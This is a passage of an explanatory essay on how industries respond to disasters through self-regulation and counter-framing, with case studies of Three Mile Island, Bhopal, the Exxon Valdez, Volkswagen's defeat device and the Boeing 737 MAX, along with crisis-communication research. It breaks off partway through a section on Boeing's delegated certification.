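# How industries respond to disasters with self-regulation and counter-framing

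## The disasters and the responses they drew

After a serious industrial disaster, governments open inquiries, victims sue and legislators propose stricter laws. The company responsible, and often its whole industry, responds with its own measures and explanations. Many of the measures are forms of self-regulation, meaning rules that firms in an industry set and apply to themselves, with or without penalties. Firms may also pay for an industry body that sets standards for them or inspects them.

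How an industry explains a disaster matters as much as the measures it takes. A frame is an account of what caused an event, who is responsible and what should be done. Counter-framing means promoting a rival account to displace one that supports stricter regulation or liability. For example, an industry that attributes an accident to poor training at one company can argue for a training standard that it runs itself. That argument is much weaker if the public blames a bad design and a lax regulator.

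Nuclear utilities, chemical makers, oil companies, clothing brands, mining firms, Boeing and Facebook have responded to disasters in some of these ways since 1979. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have had to explain incidents of their own since 2025.

### What an industry stands to lose

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, imposed new rules on the American nuclear industry. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the commission tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators, stationed at least two of its own inspectors at each plant site, and required every utility to plan for evacuating people within ten miles of a reactor.

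The accident also threatened the industry's right to operate. The commission then stopped granting operating licences and issued no full-power licence until August 1980. New York State refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to run it. Public support fell too, and one survey found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than supported it. The accident does not fully explain the industry's decline, since utilities had placed their last orders for new plants in 1978. The commission still licensed more than 40 further reactors over the following nine years.

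A disaster also gives legislators a reason to reconsider limits on an industry's liability, such as the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has capped what US nuclear companies owe after an accident. Customers and business partners may also reconsider their dealings with a company. *Crises and Crisis Management* (2017), a review of management research, describes how BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico hurt the company's finances and reputation and changed its relations with customers, employees, local communities and governments.

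Some of these losses reach companies that had no part in the disaster. Firms in an industry have a shared reputation because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. The loss or gain that one firm's disaster brings to the others is called a spillover. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the US Congress passed laws that bound American chemical companies in general, not only Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) traces the sequence. A second leak, at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, put about 100 people in hospital, and a right-to-know law on chemical hazards followed in 1986. In 1990 Congress ordered a federal safety standard for chemical processes and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

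Competitors therefore have a reason to act together. Pre-emption means taking voluntary steps that make a law less likely or weaker. A much-studied possible example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, which began in Canada in 1985. But some firms can free-ride, benefiting from the common effort without doing their share.

### Eight disasters

Most of the evidence on these responses comes from a small number of cases.

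| Disaster | Date | What happened | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | 28 March 1979 | A reactor lost cooling water and about half its core melted | No immediate deaths; about 144,000 people left the area |
| Bhopal, India | 2–3 December 1984 | More than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide India plant | Close to 3,800 immediate deaths by one widely used count; total disputed |
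| Exxon Valdez, Alaska | 24 March 1989 | An Exxon tanker ran aground in Prince William Sound | About 258,000 barrels of crude oil spilled |
| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico | 20 April 2010 | A BP well blew out, and the drilling rig exploded and sank | 11 deaths; 4.9 million barrels of oil by the US government's estimate |
| Rana Plaza, Bangladesh | 24 April 2013 | A building that housed garment factories collapsed | At least 1,132 deaths and more than 2,500 injuries |
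| Cambridge Analytica | Exposed in March 2018 | A political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data that a personality-quiz app had collected | Data of up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate |
| Boeing 737 MAX, Indonesia and Ethiopia | 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | Two airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down | 346 deaths (189 and 157) |
| Brumadinho, Brazil | 25 January 2019 | A dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine owned by Vale collapsed | 270 deaths; victims' families count 272, including two unborn children |

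Some of the disasters' tolls are more certain than others. Walker and Wellock report that epidemiologists followed the population around Three Mile Island for two decades and found no rise in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. For Deepwater Horizon, the volume of oil is uncertain, although the number of deaths is known. To set BP's penalty, a federal court found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf, well below the government's figure for the flow from the well.

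Bhopal's death toll is the most disputed. According to the National Research Council, close to 3,800 people reportedly died immediately, and estimates suggest that as many as 100,000 to 200,000 suffered lasting illness, disability or early death. The Indian government later counted 5,295 deaths for compensation, while Amnesty International has put the long-run toll above 20,000. Much of the gap depends on how many later deaths one attributes to the gas.

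The physical course of the Bhopal leak is clearer. Water got into a storage tank and reacted with the chemical inside, raising the temperature and pressure. Four safeguards should have slowed the reaction or caught the gas. Staff had moved the tank's refrigeration to another part of the plant, the scrubber for neutralising escaping vapour was not running, and the flare tower for burning it was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The water curtain was too small for a release of that size.

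### Two accounts of Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. The control panel did not show this clearly, and the operators failed to recognise that the reactor was losing coolant. The emergency cooling system started properly, but the operators then cut its flow to a trickle. Afterwards, people argued over which of these facts to treat as the cause.

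A rogue-actor account attributes a disaster to one person, team, customer or firm that broke the rules. Victor Stello, who led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection office, came close to giving such an account of the Three Mile Island accident in August 1979. According to the transcript of the commission's *Briefing on Results of IE Investigation of TMI Incident* (1979), he told the commissioners that the accident was clearly preventable. He said the basic equipment and procedures were in place, and the operators could have avoided the damage to the core by following the procedures, such as one for falling coolant pressure. His staff had also listed 35 possible violations by the utility.

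Stello said that the operators had acted on the information they had at the time, and that some of the technical violations might have been the safer course. He also acknowledged that his investigation was narrow. His team had examined only what the utility did, and its review of plant operations stopped at 8 p.m. on the first day. Two broader inquiries, one of them a presidential commission under John Kemeny, were to cover the designers, the equipment makers and the regulator's own reviewers. Stello's team could therefore note that an instrument was poor, but could not trace the problem to the people who had designed and approved it.

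The narrower conclusion, that human error was to blame, still spread. Time's *Human error is to blame* observed that the findings would be some comfort to the companies that design and build reactors. Decades later, Christofer Mowry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that every industry expert who had evaluated the accident blamed operator error, not design, though he granted that the design could have been more robust. His testimony was published by openparliament.ca.

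A system account attributes a disaster to design, management, incentives or oversight. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which the audit office of the US Congress reviewed eight investigations of the accident, reports that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, poor designs, and inadequate training and procedures. The regulator had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. Walker and Wellock add that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

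Both accounts can be true. If an accident needed a stuck valve, a confusing panel and a wrong decision, then removing any one of them would have prevented it or made it milder. Stello's claim that the operators could have saved the core is therefore not evidence that the panel was adequate. But the remedy depends on which cause is blamed. If the operators departed from sound procedures, the remedy is better training, discipline and perhaps a fine for the utility, and other reactors of the same type can keep running unchanged. If the design and the oversight were at fault, every plant with similar equipment needs changes, and so does the regulator.

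The regulator made operator licensing stricter. It also promoted a reassessment of control rooms, paid for studies of how small failures grow into large ones, and opened an office to analyse data from working plants. The utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Firms within one industry can also want to frame a disaster differently. Blaming operator error suited the reactor builders but not Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant and employed the operators. Time reported that the film the utility was showing visitors that summer attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures.

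### Two theories of what companies say

Communication scholars have tried to classify such responses and work out which succeed. William Benoit (1997) argues in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* that an accusation threatens a company's image only when an audience believes that the company is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. What the audience believes matters more than what happened. Benoit sorts the possible replies into five groups.

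- Denial. The company says that it did not do it, or that someone else did. Exxon's chairman, Lawrence Rawl, blamed state officials and the Coast Guard for the delay in cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez.
- Evasion of responsibility. The company says that it was reacting to a provocation, that it lacked information or control, that the act was an accident, or that it meant well.
- Reducing offensiveness. The company stresses its good record, plays down the harm, contrasts the act with worse ones, appeals to a higher purpose, attacks its accusers or pays compensation. An Exxon official spoke of 300 dead birds and 70 otters when Alaska was retrieving seabirds by the tens of thousands and otters by the hundreds.
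- Corrective action. The company promises to repair the damage or to prevent a repeat.
- Mortification. The company confesses and asks for forgiveness.

Benoit thinks a company at fault should probably admit it at once, but he recognises that an apology may invite lawsuits. He is sceptical of blaming an employee. Exxon blamed the tanker's captain, Joseph Hazelwood, but it had hired him and given him the ship, so at best it would share the blame. These judgements come from case studies, which cannot show how the public would have reacted to a different reply. Benoit concedes that Exxon could have done little to restore its image except wait for people to forget.

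Timothy Coombs designed situational crisis communication theory to replace judgements of this kind with predictions researchers can test in experiments. In the first of the theory's two steps, a manager uses the type of crisis to estimate how much responsibility people will assign to the organisation. People assign very little when the organisation looks like a victim, as in a natural disaster or a case of product tampering. They assign somewhat more after a technical failure, and a great deal after human error or deliberate misconduct. A record of similar crises, or of treating people badly, raises the estimate.

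The manager then picks a response that accepts a matching amount of responsibility. Denial is for false rumours. For technical accidents, Coombs recommends diminishing, which means arguing that the organisation had little control or that the harm was less than people think. Apology and compensation, which he calls rebuilding, are for the worst cases. Coombs argues that an apology for a mere accident costs more than an excuse and protects the organisation's reputation no better. It may even make people suspect that the accident was worse than they had thought. Whichever response the manager chooses, Coombs says the organisation must first warn and inform the people at risk.

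The theory offers one explanation for Metropolitan Edison's film. Coombs puts accidents caused by human error in the group that attracts the most blame, and accidents caused by technical error in a group that attracts less. A company that blames its own staff therefore moves itself into the first group, unless the public distinguishes the staff from their employer. A reactor builder can blame a customer's staff without this effect.

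### How much a response repairs

Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies published between 1990 and 2015. The more responsibility people attributed to an organisation, the worse they rated its reputation, with a strong correlation of −0.54 (0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The correlation between reputation and a response of the kind the theory recommends was only 0.23. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate that differences in attributed responsibility go with about 29 per cent of the variation in reputation, and differences in response with about 5 per cent.

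If a company takes these numbers at face value, it has more to gain from changing people's minds about who was responsible than from finding the right tone for an apology, which gives it a motive for counter-framing. But part of the strong correlation comes from the crises themselves, because people blame an organisation more when the facts are worse, and a press release can't change those facts. Ma and Zhan also found that both associations depended on which crisis researchers described to their subjects, and that the effect of a matched response depended as well on the type of crisis, the sample and the measure of reputation. In his reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepts that the results show the limits within which his theory works.

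Benoit's list has had less testing of this kind. *Prescribing versus describing* compared all five of his strategies in an experiment about a harmful product. Reducing offensiveness produced better opinions of the company than any other strategy, including corrective action and apology. This result casts some doubt on the common advice to own up and promise reform, though it comes from a single experiment on one kind of crisis.

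The larger difficulty in applying these experiments to industrial disasters is who the subjects are and what they know. Most of the experiments measure what consumers or students think of one organisation, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate an industry, or a judge setting damages, has other things to weigh. Researchers have also paid little attention to what happens to a denial once the organisation is formally found responsible, as Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016) point out in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*. After a reactor accident or an air crash there is nearly always an official inquiry, and its findings may come out months or years after the company's first statement.

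## Blaming operators and rogue employees

A company can blame one of its own people within days, long before an official inquiry reports. Six days after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, Exxon confirmed that it had fired the captain. The argument behind a dismissal like this usually has four steps:

1. Pick out the last thing a person did, or failed to do, before the accident.
2. Show that it broke a procedure.
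3. Discipline the person or expose them in public.
4. Conclude that the equipment, the rules and the management were sound, and would have worked if people had followed the rules.

After an industrial disaster, it is often easy to find a human action that immediately preceded it and a rule that was broken, because people run the plants and the rulebooks are long. Blaming the worker requires more evidence. A broken rule doesn't show that the rule was clear, that staff could follow it on a normal shift, or that the plant could survive an ordinary mistake.

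The company also has to distance itself from the person it accuses, or it will share the blame. It can disown a drunk, a saboteur or a cheat more easily than a tired worker who was following the usual routine.

### The operators at Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigators came close to this argument in August 1979, as NZPA-Reuter's *Human error main cause of accident at Three Mile Island* shows. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept that their error was the fundamental cause.

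The operators' training had prepared them for normal running but not for serious accidents. The procedures for this kind of accident were so confusing that an operator could read them as calling for the wrong actions. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The panel showed the temperature and pressure of the coolant but did not directly show that the water was turning to steam.

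Operators had also made the same mistake before. After a similar but milder accident at another plant, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, warned that operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling and that the result could be very serious next time. He urged that operators get clear instructions, but nobody had sent any when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former operator at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio recalls facing the same initial failure 18 months before Three Mile Island. If crews at two plants make the same error, the character of either crew is a poor explanation. The commission concluded that an accident like this was eventually inevitable.

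The psychologist James Reason turned this kind of finding into a general theory in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. Active failures are errors and violations by people in direct contact with a system, such as operators, pilots and ships' officers, and they usually have immediate effects. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by designers, managers, regulators and writers of procedures. They can go unnoticed for years until they combine with an active failure. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. At Three Mile Island, cutting the flow of cooling water was an active failure, while the confusing panel and the missing instructions were latent conditions that would have remained if the operators had been dismissed.

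The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, even when the operator had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses Three Mile Island as an example. The same question of how much blame operators deserve later arose over the pilots of the 737 MAX.

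Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found some support for the idea in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked people to assign blame for crashes in which a person and a computer shared control of the car. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the computer less than the human. The crashes were imaginary, though, and no company was trying to influence the answers.

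### The sabotage claim at Bhopal

Union Carbide arrived at its sabotage claim over several months. In March 1985 its investigators said that a large amount of water had entered the storage tank, but that they found it hard to explain how. The chairman, Warren Anderson, would not speculate about sabotage, and the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* quotes him as saying "I can't impute malice here at all." By the end of the year he was telling employees that a deliberate act was the only plausible explanation.

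Union Carbide was by then facing a hearing in New York on whether American or Indian courts should try the Bhopal victims' claims. Several lawyers thought the company was taking an aggressive line to push the Indian government into a settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. Company officials had not suggested who might have had a motive for sabotage.

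Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consultancy commissioned by Union Carbide, presented the best-known version of the claim in 1988. He argued in a paper for a chemical engineering conference in London that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose directly to the tank. In *Impressions of Bhopal*, the chemical engineer Macleod (2014) lists the evidence: workers with grievances, a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running, signs of altered log sheets, and a commotion during a tea break. Macleod calls it circumstantial and notes that everyone on shift at the time disputes the theory.

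The company's side has better arguments against the official Indian explanation. Government scientists concluded that water got in accidentally while workers were washing a filter more than 100 metres away, without first inserting a barrier to seal off the pipe. Critics reply that the water pressure was too low, that closed valves blocked the way, and that investigators found no water when they drilled into the connecting pipe two months later. Macleod doesn't think this rules the theory out, because the violent reaction could have cleared the pipe and nobody knows which valves the workers had opened. Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the Indian scientists, also said that a little water would have been enough to start the reaction, whereas most people now accept that about a tonne got in.

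Even if the official explanation is wrong, the cause was not necessarily sabotage. Macleod describes two other ways the disaster could have happened by accident. In one, a worker meant to connect a nitrogen hose to the tank but connected a water hose instead. Those who reject this theory point out that the two lines had different colours, labels and nozzle sizes. Macleod answers by citing an Automobile Association estimate that 150,000 drivers a year in Britain put the wrong fuel in their cars.

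Bloch and Vaughen (2024) give a more detailed innocent explanation in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, taking much of it from Union Carbide's own two reports. The pumps for moving the chemical had apparently proved unreliable, so staff used nitrogen pressure to push it out of the tank. This meant closing a vent valve, which interrupted the flow of nitrogen that kept moist air out of the vent pipes. The pipes rusted because the plant's builders had saved money by using carbon steel where the company's standard called for stainless. The rust made the chemical's vapour form a solid that clogged the pipes and valves, and staff routinely washed it out with water.

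By late October 1984 a clogged valve had probably made it impossible to pressurise the tank. Anyone who flushed that valve to get it working again would have sent water into the tank. Bloch and Vaughen infer the flushing from the condition of the valves and do not identify anyone who did it. Their account puts the water source close to the tank, as Kalelkar's does, but without assuming malice. Varadarajan had raised another problem with the sabotage theory in 1985. The safety manuals he recovered from the plant did not mention the danger of water reacting with the stored chemical, so he asked why a saboteur would know more about it than the plant's own engineers.

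At the criminal trial of Union Carbide's Indian managers, the defence also blamed one worker, but for carelessness. According to the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal's *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), defence counsel argued that a helper, Mohammed Saleem, had directly caused the disaster by washing the pipes without fitting the barrier. This contradicts the American parent company's account that the washing was harmless and someone else deliberately attached a hose.

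The court held that the disaster could not be one person's work. It convicted the Indian company and seven of its former staff, from the chairman down to an operator, of causing death by negligence. The main causes it listed included declining maintenance and training, the storage of far more of the chemical than production required, and safety equipment that was out of order. The seven received two-year sentences and, as Macleod reports, were immediately released on bail with leave to appeal.

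Union Carbide still alleges sabotage. Business Standard's *Don't blame us* reports that after the verdict, the company claimed on its website that the Indian authorities knew who the saboteur was but refused to pursue him because, as litigants, they wanted to prove that only Union Carbide was to blame. The government was suing on behalf of the victims, so it did have a motive to reject sabotage, but the company also had a motive to allege it. Dow Chemical, which acquired Union Carbide in 2001, names no cause in its own statement, *Bhopal*, and refers readers to Union Carbide's site.

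In 1985 the company argued that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice. Sabotage, if proven, would explain how the water got in, but not why the plant's safeguards were out of use that night. Macleod concludes that working safety systems could have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe, however the water got in.

### The captain of the Exxon Valdez

Exxon had better evidence against Joseph Hazelwood. The Los Angeles Times' *Legally Drunk Ship's Captain Fired by Exxon* (1989) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, announced that he was legally drunk when tested about ten hours after the grounding. Investigators could not determine whether he had been drinking on the job. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission's *Details about the Accident* (1990) cites testimony that he drank alcohol in at least two bars that day.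 About 11 minutes before the ship hit the reef, he left the bridge to the third mate, Gregory Cousins, although company policy required a second officer there. The ship was outside its traffic lanes and gaining speed.

The commission did not try to excuse the captain, but it concluded that the grounding was much more than "the error of a possibly drunken skipper". Cousins may have been awake and generally at work for up to 18 hours, although Exxon said he had slept for nearly ten of the previous 24. The ship carried 53 million gallons of oil with a captain and a crew of 19, whereas tankers in the 1950s carried about 6.3 million gallons with 40 to 42 people. Exxon argued that automation made smaller crews safe, but according to the commission's own study of crewing, automation typically reduces physical work but adds mental work.

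Hazelwood's drinking, which made him easy for Exxon to disown, was also partly a management failure. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that his doctors and fleet supervisors had recommended a job ashore, but Exxon gave him command of the Exxon Valdez. Frank Iarossi, the president of Exxon Shipping, maintained that supervisors had monitored his recovery, but they observed him at meetings arranged in advance. A Time investigation found that Exxon had repeatedly missed signs of heavy drinking and had supplied low-alcohol beer to tanker crews despite its ban on drinking aboard.

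In March 1990 an Alaskan jury acquitted Hazelwood of operating a vessel under the influence of alcohol and of two other charges. It convicted him only of negligently discharging oil, a misdemeanour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hazelwood Acquitted of 3 Charges; Guilty on 1* (1990). The safety board later found that alcohol had impaired him. The two findings are compatible because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and the board's finding of a probable cause does not.

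Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* reports that the board's finding of probable cause included the tired third mate's failure to manoeuvre the ship and the captain's failure to keep a proper watch. It also included Exxon's failure to provide a fit captain and a rested and sufficient crew, the Coast Guard's weak traffic control and the lack of effective pilot services.

### Volkswagen's software engineers

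Volkswagen's case involved deliberate cheating, not an accident. In September 2015 the company admitted to US regulators that its diesel cars contained a defeat device, software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On 8 October Michael Horn, the head of its American business, told a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the device was not a corporate decision but the work of "a couple of software engineers who put this in for whatever reason", as DW reported.

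Horn qualified the claim in his written statement, *Testimony of Michael Horn, President and CEO of Volkswagen Group of America* (2015), by noting that the investigation was only beginning. Under questioning, he agreed that his account was very hard to believe, according to CarAdvice's *Volkswagen US CEO claims emissions cheat "was not a corporate decision"*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Volkswagen's US chief testifies he was unaware of emissions cheat* reported that he had known since the spring of 2014 that the cars might not comply with the emissions rules, but had heard that engineers would resolve the problem with the regulators.

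His evidence for the claim was that, to his knowledge, no board meeting had authorised the software. Managers between the board and the engineers could still have approved it. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three US criminal charges, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and the Justice Department announced charges against six Volkswagen executives and employees. A US court later sentenced one of them, Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years in prison. In 2018 prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time of the scandal, who denies wrongdoing.

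Horn was right that engineers had taken part. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty and received a 40-month sentence. But the suggestion that a couple of engineers had acted alone proved false.

### Whether blaming a person restores trust

There is little direct evidence on whether a company regains trust by blaming or dismissing an employee after an industrial disaster. The nearest experiments concern individuals. In *When more blame is better than less* (2006), Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a video of a job interview in which an accountant faced an accusation over an incorrect tax return. The accountant apologised and either took all the blame or put part of it on others. Taking all the blame restored more trust when the accusation was of incompetence, while sharing it restored more when the accusation was of dishonesty.

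If this holds for companies, blaming others should help a firm accused of cheating, like Volkswagen, more than one accused of running a plant badly. But it may not hold with regulators, who can demand documents, unlike an interviewer who hears one apology.

Studies of financial markets look at executives rather than operators. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (2006), by Hemang Desai and colleagues, examined 146 companies that restated their earnings in 1997 or 1998. Within two years, 60 per cent had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35 per cent of similar companies. These figures do not show whether the departures helped the companies.

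David Farber's *Restoring Trust after Fraud* (2005) examined whether 87 companies recovered their credibility after US regulators accused them of accounting fraud. Within three years, the companies had raised the share of outside directors on their boards to the level of comparable companies. Neither the number of analysts following them nor the holdings of large investors increased, which suggests that their credibility had not recovered. However, companies that improved their governance had better share returns. This gives some support to changing how a company is supervised, but it does not isolate the effect of firing anyone, and better-run companies may have been the ones most willing to change.

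### Telling a true account from a convenient one

Some rogue-actor accounts are true. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people. The cockpit recording and flight data showed that he had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He had also briefly selected the same altitude on the previous flight, apparently as a rehearsal. French investigators still examined why a pilot with a serious mental illness was flying, and recommended changes to medical checks and reporting.

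Individuals can also excuse themselves by blaming a system's design. At the Bhopal trial, the lawyer for S.P. Choudhary, the plant's production manager, argued that a design defect had caused the leak and that none of his clients had been negligent. The court agreed that the design was defective but convicted them anyway, because they had known of the faults and kept the plant running. Choudhary's counsel later told the Bhopal district court that the cause was sabotage and that the investigations did not support the design-defect theory, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*. Reason himself worried in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that investigators may have gone too far in looking for causes remote from the accident.

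Reason's book gives three tests for judging an individual's culpability: whether the person intended the harm, whether they knowingly broke a workable rule, and whether someone else with the same training would have done the same thing. The Three Mile Island operators are less culpable by the last test, because another crew had already made the same mistake. Hazelwood is more culpable, because he left one tired officer on the bridge, breaking a rule he could have followed.

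Judging the company, rather than the employee, requires evidence of what its managers knew beforehand and what they did about it. Exxon's personnel records were more informative on this than the captain's blood test. A company that truly had a rogue employee should be able to show that the employee hid the act from supervisors, and that the supervisors were checking. Volkswagen could not show this, and at Bhopal washing pipes with water was an accepted routine. The size of the harm also needs explaining. If one person's act could kill thousands only because the safety equipment was switched off, whoever allowed the plant to run in that state shares the responsibility, even if the act was deliberate.

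## Boeing, the 737 MAX and who certifies aircraft

After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing maintained that pilots already had a procedure for the fault involved. Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same kind of fault. The argument over the pilots soon led to one over the Boeing employees who had approved parts of the aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

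### What the software did

The MAX updated an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the plane level.

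The plane carried two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the angle as too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots brought it back up, MCAS could push it down again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

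Boeing accepted a single sensor because it counted on the pilots as the backup. Aircraft makers rate each possible malfunction by how much harm it could do, and FAA guidance allows a single failure to have a "major" effect but not a "catastrophic" one. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major because it assumed pilots would respond within about three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesian investigators found this assumption was wrong. Boeing had not tested in a simulator how crews would cope with a failed sensor and the other warnings it set off.

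Boeing also had a test result that contradicted its assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and called the outcome catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the test in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. One slow response can't show how often crews would fail, but it should have prompted more tests.

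In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, and did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### What pilots were told

Airline pilots knew almost nothing about MCAS before the first crash. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

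Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, which had placed 200 firm orders for the MAX, Boeing would owe a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. The FAA instead approved a computer-based course that it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

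A cockpit alert should also have told crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the fault in 2020 and did not tell airlines about it until after the Lion Air crash.

### Boeing's case that crews had a procedure

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond if the stabiliser moved without a command. The FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

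Later that month the company argued publicly that existing procedures contained the right response to unwanted stabiliser movement, whatever the cause. Pilots were to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, then adjust it with a hand wheel. The company also said the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown.

Boeing's best evidence was the Lion Air plane's previous flight. The same sensor had failed and MCAS had pushed the nose down, but the crew used the switches and landed safely. However, a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, had recognised the problem and helped them. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the crew that died the next day had no warning of what to expect.

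In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid. It recommended the lightest form of training, in which pilots only read printed material. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

The FAA had calculated in December 2018 that, without a software change, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency therefore did not expect every crew to cope. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded them only on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

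### How much the Ethiopian crew could have done

Indonesia's investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. They listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor and wrong assumptions about pilots. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) calls Boeing's decisions the catalyst. The investigators also faulted the pilots' training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). One investigator said that the nine factors were connected and that the plane might not have crashed if any of them had been absent (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

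Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, commended the investigators, and the company's statement did not contest their findings (Boeing, 2019). World of Aviation reported that Boeing had by then redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors.

The Ethiopian crash caused a sharper dispute. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and concluded that the crew could not have recovered the plane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS contributed to the crash. But it argued that the crew could have regained control by following the procedures in place at the time, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. AirlineRatings' *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian MAX report* shows that the board also wanted the report to cover the airline's failure to prepare its crews. When the Ethiopians left these comments out of their final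 report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

The pilots had tried the procedure. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, they flipped the switches but could not move the stabiliser by hand. The data suggest they then restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The hand wheel is much harder to turn at high speed, and the engines were still close to take-off power. Airways quotes the NTSB's view that the crew's failure to reduce thrust "played a significant role".

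Both sides had some stake in the outcome. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and its transport ministry runs the investigation bureau. The NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where the plane was built. It does not work for Boeing, though, and had already criticised the design process in 2019, when it sent the FAA seven recommendations based on how Boeing had assessed the safety of MCAS.

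Even if the NTSB is right about the Ethiopian crew, Boeing could still have been wrong about the design. The board claims that a crew who did everything correctly would have survived. Boeing's safety rating depended on the stronger assumption that ordinary crews would reliably respond correctly while several alarms were sounding. Of the three crews that encountered this fault on passenger flights, two crashed, and the one that survived had an extra pilot.

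### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

Delegated certification is an arrangement in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff certify parts of its product. At Boeing it works roughly as follows:

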